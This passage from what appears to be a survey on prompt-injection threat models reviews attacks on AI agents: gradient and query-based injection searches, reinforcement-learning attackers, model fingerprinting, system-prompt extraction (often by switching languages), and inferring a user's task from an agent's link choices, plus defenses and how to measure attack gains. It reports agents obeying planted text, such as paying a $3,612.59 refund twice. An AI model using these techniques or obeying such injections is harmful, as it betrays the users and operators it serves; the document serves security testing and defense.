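| Time per search, tailored | 0.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time per search, general-purpose | 2.4 hours | 21.9 hours |

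Qwen3-4B is a small open-weight model from Alibaba. On this model, the TAP attack succeeded nearly twice as often without the weights as the GCG attack did with them, and it took less than half the time. The time comparison doesn't include the fees for using GPT-5 to write the injections. TAP's advantage was largest in team chat, where its tailored injections succeeded about 67% of the time, and disappeared in office work, where general-purpose GCG injections did as well or better.

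An attacker who has the weights can run TAP too, so this result shows that GCG made poor use of them, not that they are useless. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to an unstable search, and one of their experiments supports that explanation. When they replaced GCG's gradient-guided suggestions with random tokens and changed nothing else, the success rate on the chat and office tasks was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the gradient-guided version. The random version still used the model's own probabilities to decide which candidates to keep, so the experiment shows that the gradient added little, but other inside access may still have helped.

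TAP's lead also depended on which model wrote the injections. When the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker model, the success rate of general-purpose injections on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. The rate for tailored injections fell less, from 44.6% to 36.6%. A threat model for this kind of attack should therefore state the attacker model as well as the number of queries.

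Safety training in the attacker model can also interfere with the attack. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection, and sometimes wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Such failures spoiled about 47% of the unsuccessful searches until Hofer and colleagues reduced the share to about 23% by changing the attacker model's instructions and the scoring. An untuned TAP test can therefore make a target look safer than it is.

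Attack success rates against GPT-5 were under 5%, but they were higher over repeated attempts. General-purpose TAP succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30.0% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for tailored TAP. GPT-5 often avoided the attack by asking the user a question before acting.

### Transfer between language models

GCG cannot attack GPT-5 directly because OpenAI does not publish its weights, so the attacker has to develop the injection on another model first. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general-purpose injections succeeded 7.7% of the time.

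They used a single small source model and acknowledge that optimizing on several at once might have worked better. That is plausible, since combining surrogates improves image attacks. Other work confirms that transfer is difficult but possible. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), most of the methods tested on GPT-5 scored 0%, but the best scored 18.67%, and that method scored 46.67% on the older GPT-4.1.

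Altered images therefore transfer to newer commercial models much better than GCG's gibberish does. One likely reason is that the gibberish depends on how a particular model family handles particular tokens, whereas many image models have learned similar representations of pictures. If an attack developed on a small open model fails to transfer, that is weak evidence that the target is secure, because an attacker who can query the target or a close copy of it might still succeed.

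### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP's attacker model learns only within a single search and starts the next one from scratch. Reinforcement learning lets an attacker model carry what it has learned from one attempt to the next, because training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

The difficulty is that the only real feedback is success or failure. The method in Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), *Learning to Inject*, called AutoInject, has a small language model write a group of candidate texts, tests them on the target and compares each reward Rᵢ with the rest of the group:

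Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Texts with a positive A become more likely and texts with a negative A less likely. If every text in the group fails, all the rewards are the same, and there is nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues fill the gap with a second model, which estimates the probability that a new text is better than the best one so far. The full reward is:

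R = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · (probability that the text beats the best so far)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The middle part requires knowing whether the user's own task went well, which a real attacker seldom knows, and Chen and colleagues treat this part as optional. The last part gives failed attempts different scores, but these are another model's estimates, not feedback from the target.

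AutoInject had up to 260 queries for each combination of user task and attacker goal. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, it succeeded in 58.0% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best handwritten attack on each model. Both the training and the comparisons mattered most on the harder target. In the banking tasks, success on GPT-5-nano fell from 36.6% with the complete method to 25.0% without the comparisons and 17.4% without either component. On the easier GPT-4.1-nano, removing both lowered success only from 97.7% to 90.5%.

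AutoInject's advantage over TAP is less certain. Chen and colleagues report 42.5% for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6% for TAP. They took the TAP figure from earlier work by Hofer and colleagues, where it matches the result with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. With the stronger GPT-5, tailored TAP reached 44.6%.

A much smaller budget can make such an attack look harmless. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested a simplified relative of AutoInject that searched random tokens, with five queries per case and a spending cap of $25. It succeeded in none of 50 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That result shows that this method does not succeed easily on a small budget, but it provides almost no evidence about what an attacker with hundreds of queries could do.

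In *GPT-Red*, by contrast, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an attacker model against many defending models at once, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. The attacker often saw the target's full transcript and token probabilities, which is more feedback than an ordinary customer would get. The team then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in a later test GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time.

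A much smaller attacker has since done better against GPT-5.6, on different tasks. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, worked with Qwen3-4B as the attacker model and ordinary query access to the targets. At first they ran into the same problem as Chen and colleagues, in a more severe form. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of K attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

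1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65% when s is 10%, but only 1% when s is 0.1%. The untrained attacker never succeeded against the GPT-5.6 models, so it learned nothing from training directly on them.

Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker on easier targets first. The choice of easier target was critical, as their results show on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, software development and daily life. They trained only on the software cases. Luna and Terra are two versions of GPT-5.6, and Terra is harder to attack.

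| Models used for training, in order | Tested on | ASR per attempt | Success@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was too easy because an attacker that had learned to beat it still failed against Luna almost every time, which left the attacker almost nothing to learn from at the next stage. The attacker trained on all three models in the last row also improved against Luna, reaching 93.8% within ten attempts.

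These results are consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, because the tasks differed and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red itself. They also show that a success rate of zero can be misleading. Someone who had run only the tests in the first and fourth rows would have reported that a leading reinforcement-learning attack failed completely against both models.

The trained attacker also worked on models it had never encountered. Within ten attempts and without further training, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% on a DeepSeek model. The untrained attacker scored zero on all three. Fixed GCG strings had mostly failed to transfer between model families, but this attacker wrote new text for each case, and its skill at writing injections carried over. Further training on a new target, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, raised the attacker's Success@10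 from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved attacker still reached 73.9% on the next version, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

None of the targets was a Claude model, and the rates were lower on some other tasks, such as AgentDojo, where the attacker reached 29.9% on Terra within ten attempts. The threat model also gives the attacker more information than the term "black-box access" suggests. Before writing the injection, Yin and colleagues' attacker model receives the user's request and the content the agent will read. The furniture maker's colleague in sales might be able to guess much of that, but the stranger could not.

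## Gathering information about the target before the attack

Several entries in the furniture maker's table are guesses. For example, the stranger's only reason to assume that the manager's assistant has a filter is that vendors advertise filters. An attacker can often replace such guesses with facts before sending anything harmful. Security testers call this stage reconnaissance, and each fact the attacker learns moves them from black-box toward gray-box knowledge.

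MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attack techniques against AI systems, divides information gathering into two categories. Reconnaissance covers information that helps an attacker plan, such as what the victim's own websites reveal. Discovery covers what an attacker learns about a system after gaining some access to it, such as which family of models it uses. The catalog can help testers notice techniques they have overlooked, but it doesn't measure how well each one works.

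The techniques differ in what they cost and who might notice them.

| Source of information | What it adds to the threat model | Cost to the attacker | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents and software | The tools, and sometimes the operator's instructions | Some reading | Usually nobody |
| Ordinary questions to the application | The model's name or family | From three questions to a few hundred | The operator, in the logs |
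| Attempts to extract the instructions | The rules, the tools and perhaps the defenses | Often tens of messages | The operator, or a filter |
| A copy of the application | More practice queries and fuller feedback | A subscription, or hardware for an open model | The model's vendor, but not the target's owner |
| Shared files, calendars and conversations | The user's task | Little, for someone who works there | Whoever reviews the access logs |
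| The agent's web requests | The user's task and interests | A website, and a link on a page the agent reads | Anyone who reviews the agent's browsing |

A test should have a separate budget and record for reconnaissance. The testers should note the source of each finding and how sure they are of it, so that the client can check whether it is correct. Testers who wrongly conclude that the assistant runs on Claude will prepare for the wrong model, and if their attacks fail, that will be weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

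### Public documents and software

Vendors publish descriptions of their agents' tools so that other developers can build on them. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Their attacker knows which agent is under test, its public tool interface and the context of the task, but not its private instructions or safety logic. An attacker can learn the first two from the vendor's documentation, but knowing the task's context is a much stronger assumption.

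Software that runs on the customer's own computer can reveal more. Anyone can download Anthropic's Claude Code package, and people who decompiled it found the instructions for one of its subagents, the helpers to which the main agent delegates work. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used that text to check instructions they had extracted through conversation.

An attacker may also find that someone has already published the target's hidden instructions. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, point to public GitHub collections of the hidden instructions of Cursor, Devin and more than 30 other AI products, including how those products connect to their tools. Outsiders extracted these texts, so the collections are good evidence that people probe commercial AI services. An attacker whose target appears in the collections can read its instructions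 without sending it a message, although the operator may have changed the instructions since.

The furniture maker's assistant sends emails with the product's name at the bottom. The supplier has already seen this name. If the stranger receives one of these emails, they can look up the assistant's tools and subscribe to the same product.

### Finding out which model is behind an application

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that most of the models it studied could not give their own name, and some gave a wrong one. SOLAR-10.7B, for instance, identified itself as GPT-3. A model usually gives a wrong name because its developers trained it on the output of another developer's model. An operator can also instruct the model to give a false name.

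LLMmap identifies language models with an approach borrowed from network tools, which identify a computer's operating system by sending it odd inputs and studying the replies. Its developers looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that the same model answers consistently whatever its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). Requests that a model should refuse worked well because models phrase their refusals in characteristic ways. A classifier picked the right one of 42 model versions 95.3% of the time with eight questions, and about 90% of the time with three. Accuracy was 81.2% for models that the classifier had not trained on. Vendors have since replaced most of these models, but later researchers still compare their methods with LLMmap.

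One-word answers can be enough. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to name a color, a smell, a villain and so on. Most models gave similar answers, but each had a few habits of its own. For instance, a model that answered "petrichor" where others said "lavender" tended to say it again. Parikh counted each model's answers in advance, then scored every model m against the answers from an unknown one:

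score(m) = Σ log [(nₘ(c, a) + 0.1) / (Nₘ(c) + 0.1 · V_c)]

The sum runs over the unknown model's answers, where a is its answer to question c. Nₘ(c) is the number of times Parikh asked model m that question, and nₘ(c, a) is the number of times m gave the same answer. V_c is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The model with the highest score is the best match. Suppose Parikh asked each model a question eight times and V_c is 20. If one model gave the answer six times, its fraction is 6.1/10, or 0.61. If another model never gave it, its fraction is 0.01. This one answer therefore favors the first model over the second by a factor of 61 but doesn't rule out the second.

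The method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers and 54.5% of the time from ten. Parikh spent $7.20 in total checking 104 endpoints, each a particular company's service for a particular open model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, so testers should check the model's name even when the documentation states it.

Parikh mostly questioned models without a system prompt. One-line system prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and commercial applications often have much longer ones. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran 12 models with 18 system prompts, ten of them in the style of real services. LLMmap identified the right model out of 27 only 36.6% of the time. Accuracy was this low partly because LLMmap's reference answers all came from models with one general system prompt. With references from the other system prompts and only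 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4%.

AdaptPrint does better by starting from the target's own replies. It asks the target an ordinary question on the application's subject, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant, and puts the same question to every candidate model. It also gives each candidate the beginning of the target's reply to continue, and asks the target and the candidates the same follow-up question. It then picks the candidate whose text is most similar overall to the target's. With three opening questions, AdaptPrint identified the correct model 80.6% of the time and had it among its top three 90.3% of the time.

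AdaptPrint's questions are also much harder to notice than LLMmap's. When AdaptPrint's developers checked the questions against each application's subject, an off-topic filter flagged 133 of 144 cases for LLMmap and 3 of 54 for AdaptPrint. A jailbreak filter flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions and none of AdaptPrint's. An operator reading the logs would see what look like a few sensible questions from a customer.

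*Invisible Traces* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can choose the questions from those who can only watch an application's output. The furniture maker's supplier is somewhere in between, because the assistant answers his emails, but forty requests to name a reptile or a dessert would look strange in correspondence about timber. If he subscribed to the same product, he could send those requests without the furniture maker seeing them.

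These accuracy figures mostly assume that the true model is on the attacker's list. When it isn't, the attacker may still learn the model's family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that single-token answers from 165 models identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Knowing the family can be useful on its own, since GCG injections built on a small Qwen model worked far better on larger Qwen models than on GPT-5.

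An API customer can also learn about the target from the token counts on the bill. Parikh's one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o but 1,247 on Grok 4.7, which suggests that someone adds a long text before every message to Grok. The count shows roughly how long that text is, but not what is in it. Token counts do not reliably identify the model's family, however. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method that had worked perfectly during development. It produced a usable measurement in only half of the cases held back for the final test, and recognized only half of the true matches among those.

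### Recovering the system prompt

A system prompt typically describes the assistant's job, its tools and the requests it must refuse. An attacker who recovers it can fill in several entries of a threat model.

For years, attackers have been able to gather information about a target before attacking it. In 2023, an attack called HouYi inferred an application's purpose from its answers, then built an injection to suit. According to Serpa and colleagues, it succeeded against 31 of 36 commercial applications, in some cases exposing their system prompts, and ten vendors confirmed the flaws. They also cite Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots that people build on top of ChatGPT) were vulnerable to extraction.

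In their own experiment, from November 2026, Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk the model into revealing the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82%. More than half of the successes involved switching to another language, most often French.

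The 82% figure counts a single leak as a success however many attempts failed before it, so it is not an attack success rate and is closer to Success@N with no fixed N. The models also had no filters around them, and a meaningless code may be easier or harder to extract than a customer's password. Still, the result shows that an instruction to keep a secret usually fails at least once against a persistent attacker.

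Zheng and colleagues automated the choice of technique. Their agent has 14 techniques that take one message and 14 that take several, and it picks the technique s with the highest value of

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c · √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is √2. The second term is a bonus for techniques the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, the bonus is about 2.1 for a technique tried once and about 1.0 for one tried five times. The agent therefore favors techniques that have worked but keeps testing others.

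Zheng and colleagues report extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested, with 20 attempts per model. They could not see the true prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different techniques produced similar text, which could still be wrong. Parikh's bills suggest that some models on OpenRouter, the service Zheng and colleagues used, receive little or no hidden text from their vendors. Such a model might consistently describe behavior it learned in training, which an attacker could mistake for a system prompt.

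The evidence from Claude Code is stronger. When asked, it produced 6,973 tokens of instructions for the main agent. It also got its subagents to reveal theirs, and one subagent's text closely matched the version in the downloadable package, with a similarity score of 0.94.

Extraction gets harder as system prompts grow longer and applications show less of their output. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The paper's method, ExtraHerO, fills in a template section by section and uses each recovered section to ask for the next. On average, it recovered 30.9% of a prompt's key terms, such as tool names and the rules for using them, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier attack. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures may not hold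 for current ones.

They also show that scores can easily mislead. In one of their examples, the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do so scores 59 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, because most of the words match. A correct summary in different words scores less than 3. A tester who reports a recovered prompt should therefore check that its rules are right, which is easy when the client can supply the original.

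If the stranger recovers the system prompt from their own copy of the assistant the furniture maker uses, they learn the vendor's standard rules and tools, and perhaps how the assistant treats suspicious emails. They then know nearly as much about the design as the colleague does, except for anything the furniture maker has added to the settings.

### Building a copy to practice on

Reconnaissance also gives the attacker a better surrogate model. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns that an application uses an open model can download it and run white-box attacks on the copy. If the model is closed, the attacker can practice through its vendor's API, which is often less restrictive than the application. In both cases, the application's owner sees none of the failed attempts. Adding the recovered system prompt makes the surrogate more realistic, and Li, Lin and colleagues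 found that extracted prompts also made later injections more successful.

If attackers can't get the same model, they can train a surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers, or look for a similar model. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, a commercial model from the company Writer, and the open-weight Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Qwen3 235B would therefore be a sensible surrogate to try first against Palmyra X5, though the match doesn't prove that one model came from the other.

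A rehearsal helps an attacker most when it covers the task as well as the model. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can run a similar task on a comparable agent, study what it does and revise the planted text, but cannot change anything once the real run begins. In one of their attacks, a shop's agent had to issue two refunds and leave another order alone because the shop had already refunded it. In text attached to a reply from the refund system, the attacker claimed that the earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against the shop's records, found they matched, and paid the $3,612.59 again.

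An attacker could not have written such a convincing text without knowing the order and predicting the agent's steps. Liu and colleagues gave their attack generator a complete record of the agent doing the same task without interference, which is more than most attackers could get by rehearsing. They also kept only the attacks that worked. Their 479 confirmed attacks on Claude Code and Codex therefore show what good preparation can achieve, but not how often it succeeds.

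### Learning what the user has asked for

Manuals, fingerprints and system prompts describe the application, so an attacker has to get instance knowledge elsewhere, most easily from inside the target's office. The colleague in sales hears things in meetings and can read shared calendars and old messages in any channel he belongs to. These sources would easily supply the few keywords that the attacker in Yang and colleagues' benchmark needed. If he had a program that watched the shared files, he wouldn't need the keywords.

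An outsider has to infer the agent's task indirectly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) shows that an agent's browsing can reveal it. The attacker places a link to further references on a page that the agent reads while working. The link leads to the attacker's website, which offers a choice of topics. The agent opens the topic that suits its task, and the server records the choice. The attacker then divides that topic into narrower ones and offers another choice.

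For example, a user asks an agent why influenza can be more dangerous to children than COVID-19, and part of the agent's research concerns the immune response. On the attacker's site, the agent chooses biological mechanisms over clinical outcomes, and then immune response over pathogenesis. The attacker learns from these choices what this part of the research is about, although nobody told the agent to reveal anything and it never sent any private text.

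A choice among k links reveals at most log₂ k bits of information, or two bits for four links. Liang and colleagues compared this signal with five others, using four possible answers for each so that random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the attacker observes | Trials that produced a signal | Correct inferences when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% |
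| Whether it makes a request at all | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data it downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| The delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% |

Accuracy fell when more topics were offered at once, from 93.8% to 50% with 16 distinct topics and to 13% with 16 overlapping ones. Going from broad to narrow in a series of choices worked better than offering a single long list. For details four levels down, the series was right 49% of the time and the list 14%.

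Their full system, SNOOP, keeps a tree of hypotheses about the task. It takes new topics from subject catalogs and a language model, and after a failed probe it tries again or returns to a broader topic. Liang and colleagues tested it on four agents, running each on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The users' tasks were 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation with 26 simulated users.

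They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of inferred concepts that were right) and recall R (the share of true concepts that SNOOP found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 was 0.89 on the StackExchange questions, with about 6.5 probes per question, and 0.80 on facts about the users, such as their location and employment. In a control experiment with Codex and GPT-5.5, Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's choices with random ones. F1 on the StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, which confirms that the information came from the agent's behavior.

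A real attacker would have the most difficulty getting the agent to the website. Liang and colleagues first ran the tasks to see which pages the agents opened early, then added their link to about 2,600 of those pages. Under these conditions, SNOOP obtained a usable series of choices in 94% of the StackExchange runs, which is close to the success rate of an attacker whose content the agent is almost certain to read. If a stranger posted the link in a public forum, agents would probably encounter it far less often.

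If the agent reaches the attacker's site, the attacker learns about the task in time to use that information. The site receives each choice the agent makes before supplying the next page, so a later page could contain an injection written for that task. In the threat model, the stranger's entry for instance knowledge would change from "none" to "the topic of the current task", and their entry for feedback would also change.

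### What a defender can withhold or log

Withholding a model's name does little to stop an attacker from identifying it. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defense against LLMmap, their tool for identifying a model from its replies to a set of questions. The defense replaced any reply that contained a model's name or a standard refusal. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but they regained most of the lost accuracy by switching to other questions. They could identify the model even with random everyday requests if they sent enough of them.

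Hiding the system prompt is also difficult, at least when the operator relies on the model to do it. In a controlled test on four leading models, Zheng and colleagues found that instructing the model not to reveal the prompt lowered extraction quality by only 6.0%, while describing the known extraction techniques to it lowered extraction quality by 18.4%. Serpa and colleagues advise operators to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules with software outside the model. For example, if the furniture maker's assistant must never email the payroll file, the mail system should block any attempt to send it.

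Filtering the output can protect specific text much better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model had a critical leak within 300 rounds of attack, while output filtering leaked nothing in 500. But a filter can only catch what appears in the output, so it would not stop an attacker who learns from which links the agent chooses.

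Operators can log repeated questions about the assistant's instructions, sudden changes of language, and questions unrelated to its job. They could spot a crude attempt this way, but they would probably not notice AdaptPrint's questions, and their logs would not show rehearsals on a separate copy. The furniture maker can do more about the colleague by limiting who sees the manager's calendar and working files, recording who opens them, and looking for programs that monitor the shared drive.

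Liang and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defenses against SNOOP, and none lowered its F1 by more than 0.03, because following a relevant link is a normal part of the agent's job. Their own defense downloads everything a page links to, whatever the task, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. The attacker still sees the true topics, but mixed with many false ones. On the StackExchange questions, recall stayed at 0.91 while precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29, which brought F1 down to 0.39. The agent had to fetch more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long. An assistant that needs only a few websites could avoid most of this overhead by opening no others.

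## Measuring how much prior information strengthens an attack

Reconnaissance takes time and can expose the attacker, so testers need to know how much it strengthens an attack. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of information, including users' names, past conversations, keywords from the user's request and the exact request. The gains range from nothing to about 26 percentage points, but in one experiment the attacker who knew more did much worse.

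### Designing the comparison

The experiment compares two versions of an attack, one by an attacker who has a particular piece of information and one by an attacker who doesn't. The goal, target and attack budget stay the same. For example, testers acting as the furniture maker's supplier could write false invoices for 200 simulated invoice checks, quoting order numbers from past correspondence. They would then write false invoices for the same 200 checks without any order numbers. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the order numbers help the attacker.

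Measuring how much prior information strengthens an attack requires comparing success rates with and without that information. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLure, a benchmark of 320 cases that all fit the injected text to the agent's task. Attacks on an agent without added defenses succeed 28.8% of the time. To find out how much the fitting contributed, a tester would also need to run attacks with the same goals but generic text.

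Keeping the goal fixed matters because changing it can have a much larger effect than any information. In one part of APEX-Harm, the benchmark of simulated offices, Yang and colleagues planted instructions to disclose information. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed them in 1 of 14 cases when the information would leave the company by email, chat or web link, and in 15 of 16 when it would go into a shared folder or calendar that an unauthorized coworker could read. If the informed attackers had by chance been given more of the goals involving disclosure within the company, their knowledge would have looked far more valuable than it was.

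The comparison also needs to be fair to the uninformed attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the manager's name should leave it out, as a sensible attacker would. Guessing the name wrong is a separate condition, and the results below show that it can be much less effective than leaving the name out.

Information can help an attacker by getting the planted text read or by making the agent more likely to obey it. If the attack can work only when the agent reads the text, then

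ASR = ER × S

where ER is the exposure rate and S is the success rate among the runs in which the agent read the text. Let the subscript 1 stand for the informed attacker and 0 for the uninformed one. The gain from the information is then

ASR₁ − ASR₀ = (ER₁ − ER₀) × (S₀ + S₁)/2 + (S₁ − S₀) × (ER₀ + ER₁)/2

The first term is the gain from being read more often, and the second is the gain from being obeyed more often.

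To use this formula, testers have to record exposure separately from success. Yang and colleagues count a run as exposed only if a tool returned the planted instruction itself to the agent. Seeing the file's name in a list doesn't count, but an agent that reads the instruction and ignores it was still exposed. They searched for the text automatically and had a language model check the runs where the search found no match. The model's verdicts matched a person's in 38 of 40 sampled cases.

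### Names and past conversations

The AgentDojo benchmark puts injected text where the agent will come across it while doing the user's task. Its exposure rate is therefore close to 100%, so experiments on it mostly measure whether prior information makes the text more persuasive.

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the model's and user's names. Their injected message asked the agent to do something important before the user's own task. It could address the model by name, claim to come from the user by name, or do neither. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in June 2025 with attacks that tried to steal a bank customer's personal data. Both experiments used GPT-4o, so their results are not evidence about current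 models.

| Names in the injected message | ASR in 2024, all four areas | ASR in 2025, banking only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In 2024, getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 12 successes in 629 cases. Getting either name wrong roughly halved it. An attacker who added a guess at the user's name would gain 0.3 points if the guess was right and lose 22.6 if it was wrong, so guessing was worthwhile only if they were about 99% sure. Attackers therefore have reason to confirm a fact before using it.

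The 2025 experiment shows a larger gain, 4.1 points, and a much smaller penalty, but both figures are uncertain. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 16 banking tasks with four requests for data. If they ran each combination once, each case accounted for 1.6 points, so the gain came from two or three cases and the penalty from one. The attack without names succeeded in only about eight cases, so a penalty that halved its success would have removed only four. The experiment was too small to tell whether the 2024 penalty persisted.

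A past conversation gives the attacker more information than a name does. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can read an earlier conversation between the user and the agent but can't change it. The attacker picks out a fact, such as a failed transfer, and presents it as a reason for the action they want. They write one injection and get no feedback. Han and colleagues crossed this use of evidence with persuasive rewriting, which makes the request sound urgent or important.

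| | Plain wording | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence from the conversation | 24.6% | 38.0% |
| Evidence from the conversation | 29.5% | 44.6% |

Evidence added 4.9 points to the plainly worded attack and 6.6 points to the rewritten one. Rewriting added 13.4 points without evidence and 15.1 points with it. Using both added 1.7 points more than the sum of their separate gains. On these figures, persuasive writing helped the attack more than twice as much as having read the conversation, and it requires no reconnaissance.

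Han and colleagues report the four rates without naming the target model or giving case counts or margins of error, so the 1.7-point difference may well be due to chance. They also tested the attacks against five defenses. Adding evidence to a rewritten attack raised its success rate by 1.6 to 6.6 points under three defenses and lowered it by 2.0 and 2.4 points under the other two. They acknowledge that a language model wrote the conversations, that some comparisons exclude runs with errors, and that their experiments can't fully separate the effects of a message's wording, format and meaning.

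Their comparison with other attacks also suggests that a past conversation is a modest advantage. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.5-27B as the target, ContextLure succeeded 33.8% of the time. ChatInject, an attack that imitates the formatting of chat messages and doesn't use the conversation, succeeded 32.3% of the time. (The abstract of *ContextLure* gives a success rate of 67.4% on AgentDojo, but the results table lists that figure as the share of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.)

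### The exact task and the attacker model

Knowing the user's exact request should help an attacker more than knowing a name or an old conversation. Hofer and colleagues used TAP, a query-only method, to compare injections tailored to the exact task with general-purpose ones. The benefit of tailoring depended almost entirely on which model wrote the injections.

| Target | Attacker model | ASR, tailored to the exact task | ASR, general-purpose | Gain from knowing the task |
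|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | −0.2 points |

GPT-5-mini could write an injection for one specific situation but rarely one that worked in many, while GPT-5 could write both kinds. An attacker who is skilled at writing injections can therefore largely do without knowledge of the task, at least against an easy target. A tester who used only GPT-5-mini as the attacker would conclude that hiding users' tasks is a strong defense, even though it would do little against an attacker using GPT-5.

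The 25.9 points also include the effect of rehearsal. The tailored search tested its candidates on the same case it was attacking and received the agent's responses, whereas the general-purpose search tested its candidates on a separate set of 18 cases. An attacker who knows the task but can't rehearse the attack might gain less.

The tailored attack also had more computing time, because it needed a separate search for each task pair. Covering every pair once took about twenty times as long as one general-purpose search. With GPT-5 as the attacker model, the tailored attack still did no better, which is fairly strong evidence that knowing the exact task helped little on these targets. The evidence would be stronger, but the general-purpose rates rest on only four searches and the test included some of the practice cases.

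General-purpose injections still relied on some knowledge of the user's work. Hofer and colleagues developed them on office, banking and team-chat tasks and kept the travel tasks for testing. On Qwen3-4B, the injections worked almost as well on travel tasks as on the tasks used to develop them. On GPT-5, they worked at least as well on new combinations of office, banking and team-chat tasks as on the development tasks, but they never succeeded on travel tasks.

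The successful injections suggest a reason. Qwen3-4B often followed text that imitated an administrator's order, which can work in an email, a bank statement or a hotel listing. GPT-5 usually ignored such orders. The injections that worked on it looked like a normal part of the task, such as payment details on a bill or a step the agent had to complete before adding a calendar event. Because such text fits only some kinds of work, an attacker facing GPT-5 may not need the user's exact request but probably does need to know whether the agent pays bills or books hotels.

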